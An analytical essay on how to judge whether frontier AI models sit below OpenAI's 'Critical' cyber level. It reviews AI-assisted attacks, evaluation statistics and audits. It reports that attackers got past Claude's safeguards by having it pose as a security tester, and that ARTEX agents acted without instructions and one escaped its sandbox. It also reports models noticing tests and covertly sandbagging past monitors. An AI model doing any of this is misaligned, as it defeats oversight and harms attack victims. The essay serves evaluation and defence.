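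The strongest argument for a weaker model is that the weights could be stolen. Classifiers, account limits and vetting all run on the developer's systems, so none of them would restrain someone who had copied the weights. The copy would keep its trained refusals, but the thief could try to remove them with more training. OpenAI encrypts saved copies of Astra, limits who can access them, and watches for attempts to move the weights out. It has published figures on jailbreaks but no comparable test results for these protections.

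A rival could also copy some of a model's ability without stealing its weights, by training another model on its answers (distillation). The GPT-6.2 system card, as quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports stronger protections against unauthorised distillation. Wider access makes distillation harder to prevent because there are more users to watch.

For most defenders, a model below Critical that rarely refuses requests seems a better choice than a model at Critical. They can use it with less vetting, and its theft would do less damage. A model at Critical is easier to justify for the makers of browsers and operating systems, who need its extra ability and are few enough to vet carefully.

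### The case for acting quickly

OpenAI's main argument for giving defenders strong models soon is that the defenders' advantage won't last. In October 2026, OpenAI called this head start a "defender's window". If models with advanced attacking ability will spread anyway, each flaw that defenders fix now is one fewer for later attackers to use. On this view, withholding a model does some harm even when it prevents some misuse.

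Defenders may already be running out of time to prepare. OpenAI's *The defender's window is closing* states that AI agents can now carry out long hacking operations using open-weight models, which no developer can withdraw. In September, OpenAI's *Daybreak for frontline defenders* predicted that AI-enabled attacks would become far more common and sophisticated within months.

It is hard to know how much time is left. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, admits in *The Defender's Window* that the company underestimated its own models' real-world hacking ability, so its estimates of other developers' future capabilities deserve some caution. OpenAI also sells the access it wants defenders to have. Neither point shows that the argument is wrong, and the rapid improvement from Sol to Astra makes it plausible that other developers will soon reach the same level.

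But the argument supports whatever gets the most important flaws repaired in time, which isn't always the strongest model. When 1,316 findings are waiting for a patch, another thousand may do little good. The affected projects may need people to write and review fixes, and a model below Critical can help with that.

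## How much harm can a model below Critical do?

Attackers have used AI models that were probably below Critical to extort healthcare organisations, copy the records of bank customers and spy on governments. The models mostly made familiar kinds of attack faster and extended them to more targets. No documented case comes close to the thousands of casualties or hundreds of billions of dollars in losses that OpenAI counts as severe harm. But smaller harms add up, and they can grow even if no model learns a new kind of attack.

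### Early misuse of commercial models

In July 2025, an extortionist used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, against at least 17 organisations, including healthcare providers, emergency services and government bodies. According to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Disrupts AI-Powered Cyberattacks Automating Theft and Extortion Across Critical Sectors* (2025), Claude looked for vulnerable systems, collected logins, decided which data to steal, and studied the victims' finances to set ransoms of $75,000 to $500,000. Anthropic said such attacks would otherwise have needed a team. The extortionist still chose the crime and wrote standing instructions for Claude.

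Anthropic disclosed a more ambitious campaign that November. It believed a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude Code in September to try to spy on about 30 organisations, including financial firms and government agencies. CircleID's *AI System Abused in China-Linked Cyberattack, Says Anthropic* reports that 80–90% of the operation ran without direct human control, but only a handful of the intrusions succeeded. The hackers got past Claude's safeguards by telling it to act as a cybersecurity employee testing systems.

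The 80–90% figure is hard to interpret because it describes a share of the work, and the remainder may have included the decisions that everything else depended on. Michal Wozniak, an independent security analyst, dismissed the episode as exaggerated and called it advanced automation. Jones (2025), in *Spotting cybercrime is working for Anthropic's marketing*, noted that some readers found Anthropic's report vague and that such disclosures also advertise its models. Neither criticism gives a reason to doubt the break-ins, but outsiders can't check how much of the work Claude did alone.

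OpenAI's levels don't apply to Claude, but both campaigns happened months before OpenAI treated any of its own models as High, so Claude was probably well below Critical too.

A campaign in February 2026 needed less skill. *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026), a report by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), describes a low-skill attacker who used several commercial AI services to launch a widespread attack with passwords stolen in earlier incidents. The attacker reportedly got into several devices that had weak passwords and no second login check. GAO's summary doesn't name the AI services or specify what they did and what the attacker did. Any OpenAI model involved was below Critical, since the company gave no model that rating until September. AI seems to have helped the attacker reach more targets, because anyone with the stolen passwords could have tried them by hand.

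### What ARTEX is

Much of the misuse that security companies have documented since the summer of 2026 involves ARTEX. *ARTEX explained* (Shivam, 2026) describes it as an open-source penetration testing framework with no AI model of its own, which makes it a harness. The operator connects it to an outside model, such as DeepSeek, Claude or GPT, and gives it a target and a goal. ARTEX splits the goal into tasks for several agents, which run existing security tools and choose their next steps from the results.

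A developer using the name Autumn-27 published ARTEX in July for authorised testing and withdrew it on October 8, after reports of attacks. By then the code had more than 12,000 forks, or independent copies, according to Help Net Security's *ARTEX goes from pentesting tool to attacker staple in three months* (2026).

Nobody knows how many criminals use ARTEX. The security company Check Point found 1,608 live ARTEX consoles on the public internet. Censys, which scans the internet, found 1,465, but about 650 were in two blocks of identically configured hosting. Infosecurity Magazine's *ARTEX Offensive AI Tool Activity Far Exceeds Reported Campaigns* (2026) reports that only about a tenth of the hosts also ran something else that Censys classifies as a threat. Some of the others may belong to legitimate testers. The software company WorkOS began testing its own systems with ARTEX after a researcher's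 ARTEX agent escaped its test environment and broke into a WorkOS system.

Attackers prefer Chinese models. DeepSeek's Flash models dominate because they are capable, fairly cheap, and show no observable guardrails when the user presents the work as penetration testing, according to an FBI alert quoted in The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks* (2026). OpenAI hasn't rated these models, but what the models have done with ARTEX looks well below Critical. Microsoft found that ARTEX uses only existing techniques, according to Help Net Security's *Chinese and North Korean state hackers add ARTEX AI framework* (2026), and Google's researchers called the current use of such tools unsophisticated but effective.

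### What the agents achieved and what people still did

In late September and early October 2026, someone used ARTEX to steal data from South Korean financial firms. According to the FBI, about 67,000 people were affected. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese Hacker Deployed AI in Campaign Against South Korean Banks* (2026) reports that the attacker ran ARTEX mainly on a DeepSeek model and used Zhipu AI's GLM and xAI's Grok for other sessions. Claude is known only to have helped look for places to sell the data. The suspect may be a single 26-year-old, according to The Business Times' *China-based suspect in South Korea bank hacks used AI, Claude tools* (2026).

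In a larger campaign, a person directed the agents. CrowdStrike, a security company, found that a China-linked group it calls Vapor Panda had used one ARTEX controller against more than 200 organisations in 11 days. The operator told the agents which passwords to extract and asked them to find machines without CrowdStrike's software. Adam Meyers of CrowdStrike said a human hacker typically enters up to 40 commands an hour, while ARTEX could exceed 1,500. According to The Vanguard USA's *CrowdStrike* (2026), the company estimates that about 140 of the targets were compromised, including cases in which it had only moderate confidence. It confirmed further activity inside the networks of nine targets.

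Other claims about ARTEX need similar care. The Vanguard USA's account of the FBI alert says a compromise of ConnectWise, which sells IT management software, gave attackers access to more than 2,250 customer systems. But NDTV Profit's *AI-Powered Hacking Threat* (2026) says the same alert reported attempted sign-ins, and Help Net Security's account of Microsoft's findings also describes attempted sign-ins. TechRadar's *Microsoft says Chinese and North Korean hacking groups are now actively using* links ARTEX to thefts from three American intelligence agencies, but it cites no source for the link and misdates the tool's release by a year.

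Check Point could see three smaller campaigns in much more detail, because ten misconfigured ARTEX installations exposed their full databases. The operators mostly set a goal and then asked about progress. The results in the table come from IT-Online's *How autonomous agents are being carrying out attacks* (2026) and Spider's Web's *Program sam szuka otwartych drzwi w internecie* (2026).

| Goal | Running time | What the agents got | What the operator could use |
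|---|---|---|---|
| Certificates for signing iPhone apps | About two weeks | More than 300, with passwords | 3 |
| Logins for a mobile game | About five days | More than 190,000 | About 6,000, estimated from a sample |
| Cryptocurrency | Four days | 230 security findings across 292 objectives | No money |

In the cryptocurrency campaign, some agents reported thefts that had never happened, because a website had returned "success". More worryingly, one agent found exposed cloud credentials that let it tamper with apps a cryptocurrency service was distributing, worked out what that made possible, and did it without instructions. This resembles the part of the Critical definition about devising an attack from a broad goal, but the target was far from hardened, since it had left its credentials where anyone could read them. A model can therefore act with very little human direction and still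 be below Critical.

### Why harm can grow without new ability

The harm from hacking depends on how many attacks people attempt, how often they succeed and how much damage each successful attack does. Suppose a gang attacks ten companies a month by hand and breaks into two. If agents let it attack a thousand companies a month, but its success rate falls from 20% to 2%, it breaks into twenty, ten times as many as before.

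The running costs are low enough to make this plausible. Check Point estimated that the AI used in the certificate campaign cost $700 to $1,500, or roughly $230 to $500 for each usable certificate. Some attackers don't pay even that. Amazon described an operation in which attackers used stolen keys to AI services to get the computing that found more keys.

The number of attackers can also grow. The FBI said ARTEX lets people with "minimal technical expertise" run complex operations against several targets at once. In WOKV's *What is ARTEX*, Meyers argues that people who once lacked the skill for such attacks now need only the intent. But he adds that the tools have not created new kinds of flaw, so defenders know how to stop them.

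Attackers who work at this speed are easier to notice. In one campaign, a group made more than 151,000 failed attempts to sign in to Microsoft accounts. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre says such tools "trade stealth for speed", though it warns that later ones may be harder to detect. Easier detection mostly helps organisations that have someone watching their logs, so the extra attacks will probably do the most harm to the organisations least able to deal with them.

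Even a large increase in break-ins could stay below OpenAI's definition of severe harm. If each break-in cost $1 million, attackers would need 200,000 of them to cause $200 billion of damage. A steady rise in ordinary crime might not count, whatever its total cost, because the harm must also be immediate or irreversible.

Attackers can also study a patch to learn where the flaw was. Michael Daniel, a former White House cybersecurity coordinator, told AFP that attackers have historically exploited 5% or 6% of known flaws and that nothing suggests the rate is rising. But they now need less time. In Khaleej Times' *'Tech debt coming due'* (2026), he says that a proof of concept used to take a month or two to appear and about as long again to reach criminals' toolkits, and that the process now takes hours or days.

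Even if attackers exploit a constant share of flaws, attacks can increase as the number of flaws grows. At 5%, attackers would exploit about 75 of the roughly 1,500 serious flaws that Epoch AI counted for June 2026, compared with about 21 in the previous record month. This estimate is rough because Daniel was talking about flaws in general, and attackers may prefer serious ones.

An early sign of the faster pace came in 2025. Twelve hours after Citrix disclosed flaws in its networking products, attackers on an underground forum claimed to have exploited them with HexStrike AI, an older tool similar to ARTEX (Cybernews' *Cybercrime revolutionized with an AI "brain" that unleashes automated cyberattack mayhem*). This evidence is weak because it rests on the attackers' own claims.

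### The PHP flaws of October 2026

Roughly 70% of websites use the programming language PHP. In 2024, one of its developers found the root cause of a serious flaw, but nobody could show how an attacker would exploit it. The possible fixes risked breaking other software, and the discussion stalled, according to Clubic's *Ces failles critiques de PHP dormaient depuis des années* (2026).

On July 30, 2026, researchers from the security company Calif began auditing PHP with OpenAI's tools at the request of the PHP Foundation, which maintains the language. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says ChatGPT Sol helped uncover critical PHP flaws* (2026) reports that by August 11 a Calif researcher had found an exploitable flaw, which OpenAI's own researchers found the same day. Wiz, a security company owned by Google, later investigated PHP with GPT-5.6 Sol and Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The work uncovered two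 critical flaws that could let an attacker run code on some servers without logging in.

Calif's work is the clearest evidence about a model below Critical, because its researchers relied on Sol in particular. They also relied on their own expertise, and one of them, Ryan Austin, cautioned that no model finds every bug "with simple prompts". Wiz claims that one of its researchers did in a week what would once have taken a team of specialists months. Wiz sells security products, so the estimate deserves some caution, but attempts to exploit the flaw by other means had failed for two years, so a large gain is believable.

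This is the strongest case against assuming that a model below Critical can't contribute to a disaster. With Sol's help, skilled people built a working attack on software that most websites use. The result is still consistent with Sol's rating because experts guided the model, as they did with the Polish router flaws. Tom's Hardware objects that without AI, perhaps nobody would ever have exploited the flaws, which would have made them harmless in practice. That would be reassuring only if no attacker could get a similar model.

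Attackers were already trying to exploit the flaws when PHP released its fix on October 21. Amazon had recorded an attempt against a decoy system on October 17, and Mint reports in *Decade-old PHP bug puts websites at risk* (2026) that it doesn't know how the attackers had learned of the flaws. Details then leaked when Calif published a demonstration video by mistake, and the PHP Foundation alleges that another company shared patch information about six hours early. Cloudflare, which protects websites, saw thousands of attempts in the ten hours before the announcement, tens of thousands in the 45 minutes after it, and eventually millions.

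AI clearly helped the defenders find and exploit the flaws, but its role in the attacks is much less certain. Experts quoted by Mondaq (2026) warned that AI could reverse-engineer the patch with little effort, and one predicted the "mass compromise" of vulnerable servers. These were predictions, and press accounts of what Amazon and Cloudflare saw don't say whether the attackers used AI. The leaks could explain the speed of the attacks without AI. MeriTalk's *CISA Urges Immediate Patching of Critical PHP Flaws* (2026) reports that early proof-of-concept exploits were already circulating.

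The damage is also uncertain. Amazon said attackers were exploiting the flaws broadly, but the PHP Foundation had seen no successful attack by October 24, according to The Vanguard USA's *PHP2Shell* (2026). Cloudflare gave defenders a head start by turning on protections about nine hours before the announcement, and Britain took 32 government services offline, largely as a precaution.

Many websites remained at risk after the patch. Tom's Hardware's *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (2026) reports that 73% of PHP installations run unsupported versions. Their owners have to upgrade, which can break a site, or find some other protection.

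Urgent patching can also do harm. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, attributes some outages in November, including those at banks, to a rush of fixes for flaws found with AI. Many people suspected cyberattacks that month, but they were wrong in at least one case. The US transportation secretary blamed a nationwide halt to flights on a badly configured router (MeriTalk's *As AI Cyber Threat Increases, Congress May Act*).

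### What safeguards at High can prevent

OpenAI has a good reply to much of this. It never claimed that models below Critical were harmless, which is why it requires safeguards before releasing a model at High. Critical is meant for unprecedented harm, and if it also covered ordinary crime, it would be useless for identifying the most dangerous models.

Sol's safeguards would also have made the PHP work harder for a criminal, since Sol completes almost none of the most sensitive security requests from users with ordinary access. But Sol is easier to jailbreak than Astra, so its safeguards rely more on classifiers and account monitoring.

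Check Point found that one operator switched to more permissive Chinese models after triggering the guardrails on Anthropic's Opus 5.5. The guardrails stopped Anthropic's model from helping, at least for a while, but did not make the intended victims any safer. In the South Korean case, Claude received requests about where people sell stolen data, and a filter designed to detect exploits could easily miss such requests.

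### What one developer's restraint achieves

A developer can close an attacker's account, but the attacker can switch to an open-weight model, which nobody can recall. If open-weight models keep catching up, holding back a more capable model mostly delays the harm rather than preventing it.

Limiting access to a model can also affect how quickly other companies catch up. Three American agencies accuse six Chinese companies of training their models on the answers of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, and say this has narrowed the gap with American systems. ExecutiveGov's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of China AI Distillation Campaigns* (2026) lists the makers of DeepSeek, Kimi and GLM among the six. Attackers have used all three of these models. If the accusation is right, companies can copy some of the hacking ability of a widely available model below Critical into models that lack its safeguards. Limiting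 access would slow this copying, but not the progress other companies make on their own.

How much a delay helps depends on what defenders do with it. PHP's developers and their partners took about ten weeks to fix an exploitable flaw. If an open-weight model had matched Sol six months after Sol's release, they would have finished before then. The owners of sites running unsupported PHP might not have been ready after two years. Once a rival released a comparable model without safeguards, OpenAI's framework would let it relax its own. Those owners would still need more time, but OpenAI could no longer give it to them by keeping its safeguards in place.

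## How could an outsider check that a model helps defenders and is still below Critical?

An outsider would need different evidence for each claim. To show that a model is below Critical, testers have to try hard to make it compromise well-defended systems, then explain why their failure is good evidence that the model can't do it. Showing that it helps defenders requires comparing teams that have the model with similar teams that don't. Outside testers have done useful parts of the Critical testing for GPT-5.6 Sol. The evidence on helping defenders is more limited, and much of it concerns other models.

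### What repeated failure proves

A model that fails ten times in a row may still succeed about a quarter of the time. If each run is independent and has the same chance of success, p, the chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians commonly set the upper limit on p at the value that makes this chance 5%, which is p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n). If the true success rate were higher, that many failures in a row would be surprising.

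| Failures in a row | 95% upper bound on the success rate |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |

A success rate of 2% or 3% may sound negligible, but an attacker can keep trying. At 2%, 100 independent attempts have about an 87% chance of at least one success. GPT-6 Astra's median run on AISI's Zero Energy network cost $429. At that price, a model that succeeded once in 50 runs would cost an attacker about $21,000 per success, which a ransomware gang could easily afford. (A real company might notice the 49 failures, of course.)

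Published tests often have few runs under the conditions that matter most. In The Last Ones, an earlier simulated network, AISI gave three older models about 15 runs each with up to 10 million tokens, but only about five each with up to 100 million, which is closer to what a serious attacker would spend. None of the models finished, but five failures at the larger budget are compatible with a success rate of up to 45%.

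Sol's failures on Zero Energy are weak evidence for the same reason. If AISI ran Sol 12 times, as it did GPT-6.2 Astra, Sol's true success rate could be as high as 22%. The comparison with GPT-6 Astra is much better supported, because a model with a 22% success rate would almost never succeed 11 times out of 11. A dozen runs can therefore show that one model is better than another without showing that the weaker one can't do the task.

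The formula also overstates the strength of the evidence, because runs of one model aren't fully independent, and 20 of them may provide only as much evidence as far fewer independent runs. The bound applies only to the version of the model, the tools and the budget that the testers used. No model had completed Cooling Tower, another of AISI's simulated networks, until AISI tested a newer version of Claude Mythos Preview, which completed it in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI concluded that later versions of the same model can meaningfully change its estimates, even without a new release. It also suspects that the Astra models can do more than it saw on Zero Energy, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

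### From one target to many

A hundred failed runs against one browser are good evidence that the model rarely breaks that browser, but we learn almost nothing from them about phones, databases or industrial controllers, which have different designs and flaws. Since the first Critical condition concerns "many" systems, the number of separate targets matters more than the number of runs on each.

The same formula works for targets if the testers choose them at random. If they draw 20 from a list of 500 hardened systems and the model breaks none of them, it might still be able to break up to 14% of the list, or 70 systems, which most people would call many. To lower that bound to 1%, the testers would need about 300 targets.

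Irregular's FrontierCyber suite has more variety than most tests, but few targets at the highest difficulty. In July, Sol failed all nine challenges rated elite, and in September, Astra failed all seven. If the targets were a random sample, seven failures would be compatible with a model that can break about a third of such targets. Astra's failures are therefore consistent with its Critical rating, and Sol's are only weak evidence for a lower rating.

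The difficulty ratings can also change, because Irregular estimates how hard a challenge is before each run and then adjusts the estimate based on how models did. This is a sensible way to build a benchmark, but the adjustments may explain part of Sol's puzzling improvement on "hard" challenges between July and September. A reader would need scores on a fixed set of challenges to find out.

### Models that recognise a test

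Testers also have to check whether the model performed as well as it could. Someone who wants to show that a model is below Critical hopes for a low score, and a model that holds back will get one.

Recent models often recognise that they are being tested. When OpenAI replayed internal coding tasks, Astra's written reasoning showed this awareness in 9.6% of cases and Sol's in 2.8%. In scenarios from Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, Astra mentioned being evaluated in 41.1% of samples at one high reasoning setting and in 50.6% at the maximum. These figures exclude any awareness the models did not write down.

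A model that recognises it is being tested won't necessarily score lower on hacking. Most hacking tests look like puzzles, and a model that recognises a puzzle may simply try to solve it. But in a version of ExploitGym containing its hardest problems, Astra's reasoning about the test was largely about whether the task was deliberately impossible. A model that decides it is may give up early, and its score would then understate what it could do against a real program.

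Deliberate sandbagging is a more serious problem. OpenAI told Astra and Sol to do badly on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge, and accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When it also told them to hide what they were doing, a monitor that read their reasoning still caught nearly all of Sol's deliberate errors but fewer than 11% of Astra's. OpenAI admits that if Astra tried to sandbag covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it reliably".

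These results are more reassuring about Sol's rating than about later ones. Sol's sandbagging was detectable on the knowledge test, and on a coding test it didn't underperform even when told to. OpenAI told both models to sandbag, so the experiment doesn't show that either does it unprompted. But the monitor OpenAI uses in practice did worse, missing almost all of both models' deliberate errors on the knowledge test.

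GPT-6.2 Astra may already be a harder case. thezvi reports that it showed more signs of awareness than its predecessor, and that it scored slightly lower on OpenAI's basic biology tests while one outside evaluator found large improvements. thezvi suspects that the model noticed some of the tests and held back. This is a guess, since different tests can disagree for more ordinary reasons, but an outsider who saw only the lower scores couldn't rule it out.

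One partial remedy is to train a copy of the model on similar tasks and reward it for success, which makes deliberate underperformance harder to sustain. Another is to use records of real work, where there are fewer signs of a test. If a model spent months looking for flaws in a customer's code and never finished an exploit, that is slightly stronger evidence that it can't than the same failure on a test.

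### A test that could support "below Critical"

The testers should start by writing down which systems count as hardened and critical and what share of them would count as "many". OpenAI has published neither. Suppose the testers settle on 10%. They could then draw 30 systems at random from the list and run the model against each. If it broke none, the 95% upper confidence bound on the share it can break would be about 9.5%, just low enough to support the claim that it can't break "many".

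That calculation assumes that the testers would notice if the model could break a target. If the model succeeds against some system in only 5% of runs, ten runs have a 40% chance of revealing it. The testers therefore need to do many runs per target or state what success rate they could have missed. AISI has published a tool called optstop that can help divide the testing budget. It continues testing where the results are uncertain and stops where the estimate is already precise.

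Computing costs needn't be prohibitive. At $429 a run, ten runs on each of 30 targets would cost about $130,000, though browser research with dozens of agents working for days would cost more. People are the scarcer resource, since AISI and its partner took five months to build one network.

The test has to target current releases with their normal protections on, and the flaws have to be unknown, because the model may remember a published exploit, as Astra did on ExploitBench. The outsider also has to check the scoring. OpenAI added a further review after finding that the public version of SEC-Bench Pro couldn't reliably detect whether a model had triggered the intended flaw.

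Testers must also remove refusals, and they need a rule for any that remain. In its biology tests, OpenAI counts each refusal as a correct answer to get a cautious upper estimate. On one test of practical laboratory knowledge, this raised Astra's score from 63.33% to 90%, enough to cross the warning level. The same rule would suit hacking tests that a model takes with some of its safeguards on.

OpenAI's biology tests also have published pass marks. OpenAI set some at the score of experts at the 80th percentile, and it consulted 14 outside experts for one test of the Critical level. The Astra system card gives no pass marks for its cyber benchmarks, so a reader can't tell whether the people who made the decision found a score of 30% on ExploitGym reassuring or alarming. OpenAI could publish the marks if they exist, and if they don't, the testers should set them before anyone sees a result.

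A test of a model thought to be below Critical should also be run on a model known to be above it. In medicine this is called a positive control, a sample that should give a positive result if the test works. Zero Energy had a positive control, because Astra succeeded on the network where Sol failed. OpenAI has published no such control for VulnLMP. If Astra failed VulnLMP too, Sol's failure there would be very little evidence that Sol is below Critical.

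Given what happened at Hugging Face, the testers should run the model both alone and in large groups whose members can share what they find. They should also give the model's unfinished exploits to human experts and record how long the experts take to complete them. This would show how near the model is to the threshold, though success with an expert's help wouldn't make it Critical. A slightly better harness might soon replace an expert who needs 20 minutes, while a task that takes an expert three weeks would leave a real margin. Help Net Security reports that AISI didn't measure help to human attackers on Zero Energy, so outsiders don't have this measurement for Sol.

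These tests are dangerous to run, because a good test of escape and intrusion gives a model the means and the incentive to do both. OpenAI learned this in July, and AISI has published its own report on unsanctioned behaviour by agents during a cyber test. In October it described changes to the security of its evaluations and said that work remained. Outsiders will need comparable containment to repeat a developer's tests, which limits who can do so.

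Finally, a rating should be dated, and it should lapse when the developer retrains the model, when a new harness clearly improves the model's scores, or after a fixed period, whichever comes first. Six months seems reasonable, though any number would be somewhat arbitrary. OpenAI says it watches for better ways to draw out a model's abilities and reassesses its tests "as needed", but it sets no timetable.

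### A fair trial of help to defenders

A long list of flaws found with a model is weak evidence that the model helped. The same team might have found most of them without the model, or found fewer but fixed more. Researchers have to randomly assign teams to work with or without the model to separate its contribution from the team's.

Three groups of defenders would be better than two. One would use ordinary tools, one would add a model below Critical, and one would add a model at Critical. Comparing the first two groups would show whether the weaker model helps, and comparing the last two would show what defenders lose by not having the stronger one. All the teams should get the same software, time and internet access.

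Such a trial is feasible because researchers have run a similar study in a more sensitive field. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) describes a study that tested whether a pre-release model helped non-experts with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear tasks, compared with what they could do using the internet. The organisers invited more than 7,000 people, vetted over 2,000 who registered, and ended up with 527 usable teams. They tried to balance experience with language models across their three groups.

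That last precaution matters in security too. In a study of 41 people at a hacking contest, *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) found that contestants who knew little about such contests but were good with AI scored competitively, while those with moderate contest skills who were new to AI solved few challenges. If one group in a trial had more people practised at using AI, the researchers could easily mistake the effect of their skill for the effect of the model.

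They would need to count more than flaws:

| Measure | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Confirmed flaws, by severity | Shows whether the team found anything worth fixing |
| False alarms | Each one costs a maintainer time |
| Hours from report to working patch | Finding a flaw protects nobody until someone repairs it |
| Reviewers' hours | Shows whether the model saved work or moved it to somebody else |
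| Patches that break something or fail against a new attack | A bad repair can leave users worse off or falsely reassured |

An invented example shows why reviewers' hours belong on the list. Without the model, a team sends 15 reports, of which 10 describe real flaws, and each report takes three hours to check. That is 45 hours, or 4.5 per real flaw. With the model, the team sends 80 reports, of which 20 describe real flaws, and checking them takes 240 hours, or 12 per real flaw. The team could truthfully say it found twice as many flaws, but the maintainers, who may be volunteers, spent almost three times as long on each one.

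*Helpful or Harmful?* (2026) sets out a controlled experiment for testing repairs, in which people patch vulnerable programs with or without a language model. They get up to 30 minutes for each program, and both groups can use the web. Participants can run one set of tests as often as they like, but a hidden set runs only when they submit the final patch, to expose fixes that merely satisfy the visible tests. The task description doesn't reveal where the flaw is, so the experiment covers diagnosis as well as repair. But the tasks are short, so the experiment wouldn't show a company how repairs go over months, on a large program, when colleagues have other work to do.

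### Evidence from Project Glasswing

Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to some companies and not to others, which created the nearest thing to such a trial at full scale. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) compared 13 large American firms that had early access with Chinese technology firms, which Anthropic's terms exclude. Relative to the Chinese firms, those with access more than doubled the number of flaws they disclosed, an increase of about 36 per firm each month. They disclosed about two and a half times as many high-impact flaws, and they took no longer than before to fix flaws reported to them.

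The share of those firms' flaws that attackers exploited within a month of disclosure fell by 0.9 percentage points, from 1.4% before the launch, but the number of exploited flaws didn't change. If firms disclose many more flaws and attackers exploit as many as before, the share must fall, even if attackers would never have found the extra flaws. The result is good evidence that publishing more flaws didn't cause a surge in attacks, but weaker evidence that the model prevented any.

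Anthropic didn't choose the firms at random, and Chinese firms follow different disclosure rules, though Mosk found no sign that Chinese disclosure practice changed at the launch. Outside researchers who had worked only on the selected firms' code reported 57% fewer flaws there afterwards and about two and a half times as many elsewhere. Giving the model to one group of firms therefore changed how much free help the others got, and any future trial would have to allow for this.

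This evidence is only indirect for a model below Critical, because Mythos Preview has no rating on OpenAI's scale. The excluded firms also had weaker AI tools of their own, so the study measures the advantage of a stronger model over weaker ones. It can't show whether anybody installed the fixes. In a more modest effort, AISI spent two weeks using several frontier models to look for mistakes in a test version of its own cloud system. It found and fixed several real problems, but without a comparison team it can't say how many its staff would have found unaided.

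### Measuring attack and repair together

A model's attacking and defending abilities matter most relative to each other, so it makes sense to test both on the same flaws. Heldt, Turk and colleagues (2026) did this in *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?*, using 209 publicly known flaws in how programs handle memory. For each flaw, a model had to write an attack that reproduced the signs of exploitation and, separately, a patch that prevented them.

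| Model | Successful attacks | Successful repairs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 201 | 178 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 167 | 120 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 161 | 175 |

GPT-5.3-Codex managed 40 fewer attacks than GPT-5.5 but only three fewer repairs. This supports the case for using weaker models for defence. It is the clearest example I know of in these results of a model that repairs well despite being much worse at attacking. But the flaws were public, so the models may have seen some of the answers in training. Reproducing a known fault is also far easier than breaking a hardened system.

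On flaws whose details weren't public, repair scores were higher than attack scores in two of the five software environments and lower in the other three. Sol scored 0.133 for attack and 0.233 for repair on a scale from 0 to 1, but this gap may not mean that it is a better defender than attacker. GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, two open-weight models, scored 0.593 and 0.519 for attack, and it is hard to believe that they are really about four times as good as Sol at attacking. Sol may have refused or held back on some of the tasks, in which case its low attack score partly reflects its safeguards. The two roles also have different scoring rules, so a higher repair score doesn't strictly mean that repair was easier.

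The most useful result for defenders is that another exploit succeeded in 92 of the 524 cases (18%) where a defending model's patch had stopped the original one. The cases aren't independent, and some captured work in progress, so 18% isn't a general failure rate. The result is still a good reason to test every patch against new attacks before counting it as a repair.

Heldt and colleagues measured what models do by themselves. To measure how much models help people, researchers would have to give human attackers and human defenders the same model and compare the gains on each side. A model could do well alone but help people little, or the reverse. Sol, for example, might rarely finish an exploit alone but still save an expert attacker weeks, just as it helped the researchers who worked on PHP.

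### Who can check today

Several organisations can already test parts of the first claim, mostly because developers let them in.

| Who | Access | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| AISI | Early access to models, with cyber safeguards off for Zero Energy | Short of time for some tests of Astra; on long simulated cyber tasks, up to 80% of the summaries of its reasoning were missing |
| Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), AISI's American counterpart | Tests models independently of their developers | Its ExploitBench results concern known flaws |
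| Irregular | Sol without the cyber safeguards that customers face | Had to leave out technical details of flaws that may still be unpatched |
| METR | Six days at OpenAI and about 1,300 transcripts from the Hugging Face incident | Studied the agents' behaviour and didn't rate the models; OpenAI could remove non-public information |
| Apollo Research | Three days with Astra, two of them with its reasoning visible | Considered its own low rates of misbehaviour weak evidence |
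| Vetted researchers | A Daybreak Blue account, in the case of Heldt and colleagues | The model still refuses some requests |

The two government institutes are the most independent of these, but their scores are hard to compare with other testers' scores. According to Mosk, Mythos Preview scored 57.2 on ExploitBench in CAISI's evaluation. OpenAI reported a score of 78.5% for Sol on a test of the same name and claimed that Sol matched Mythos Preview on it. The scoring or set-up must have differed a lot, so readers can't safely compare two testers' scores until both have published how they ran the test.

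No group in the table has done the full check for Sol. AISI tested it on networks, Irregular tested it on products, and METR studied an incident in which other agents did most of the damage. OpenAI would still have to provide the missing details of VulnLMP.

Open-weight models will make some of this easier. Help Net Security reports that Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre expects open models to have hacking abilities comparable to Astra's during 2027. Any competent group could then run the full set of tests without a developer's permission. The group would be testing a different model, but could at least learn which tests distinguish models at Critical from those below it.

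### What the law adds

OpenAI's framework leaves outside testing to the company's discretion, and a legal duty could make it less optional.

Illinois, with SB 315, and California, with a law on auditors, have begun to turn to outside audits. How much an audit helps here depends on what the auditor examines. An auditor who checks that a company followed its own framework could confirm that the Safety Advisory Group met, read the report and made a recommendation. That would be useful, but the group could still be wrong about the model. To check the rating, an auditor would need the raw results, including failed and abandoned runs, and the right to repeat some tests with the model's refusals removed. The auditor would also need people who can recognise a nearly finished exploit, and most of them already work for security companies or AI developers.

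The European Union has stronger powers on paper. Under the AI Act, the European Commission can demand documents from the developer of a general-purpose model. If those aren't enough, it can require access to the model and evaluate it, either itself or through independent experts it appoints. Since August 2026 it has been able to fine developers who don't cooperate. Developers who follow the EU's Code of Practice also agree to use independent evaluators for their riskiest models, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or no qualified evaluator is available.

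The Commission could obtain the evidence behind a model's rating, and its experts could run the kind of test described above, but it wouldn't decide whether the model is Critical, because that is OpenAI's term and not the EU's. Neither these powers nor an audit of safety practices would do much to verify the claim that a model helps defenders. Companies make that claim in their marketing as well as in their safety reports, and customers may be better placed than regulators to insist on a proper trial.

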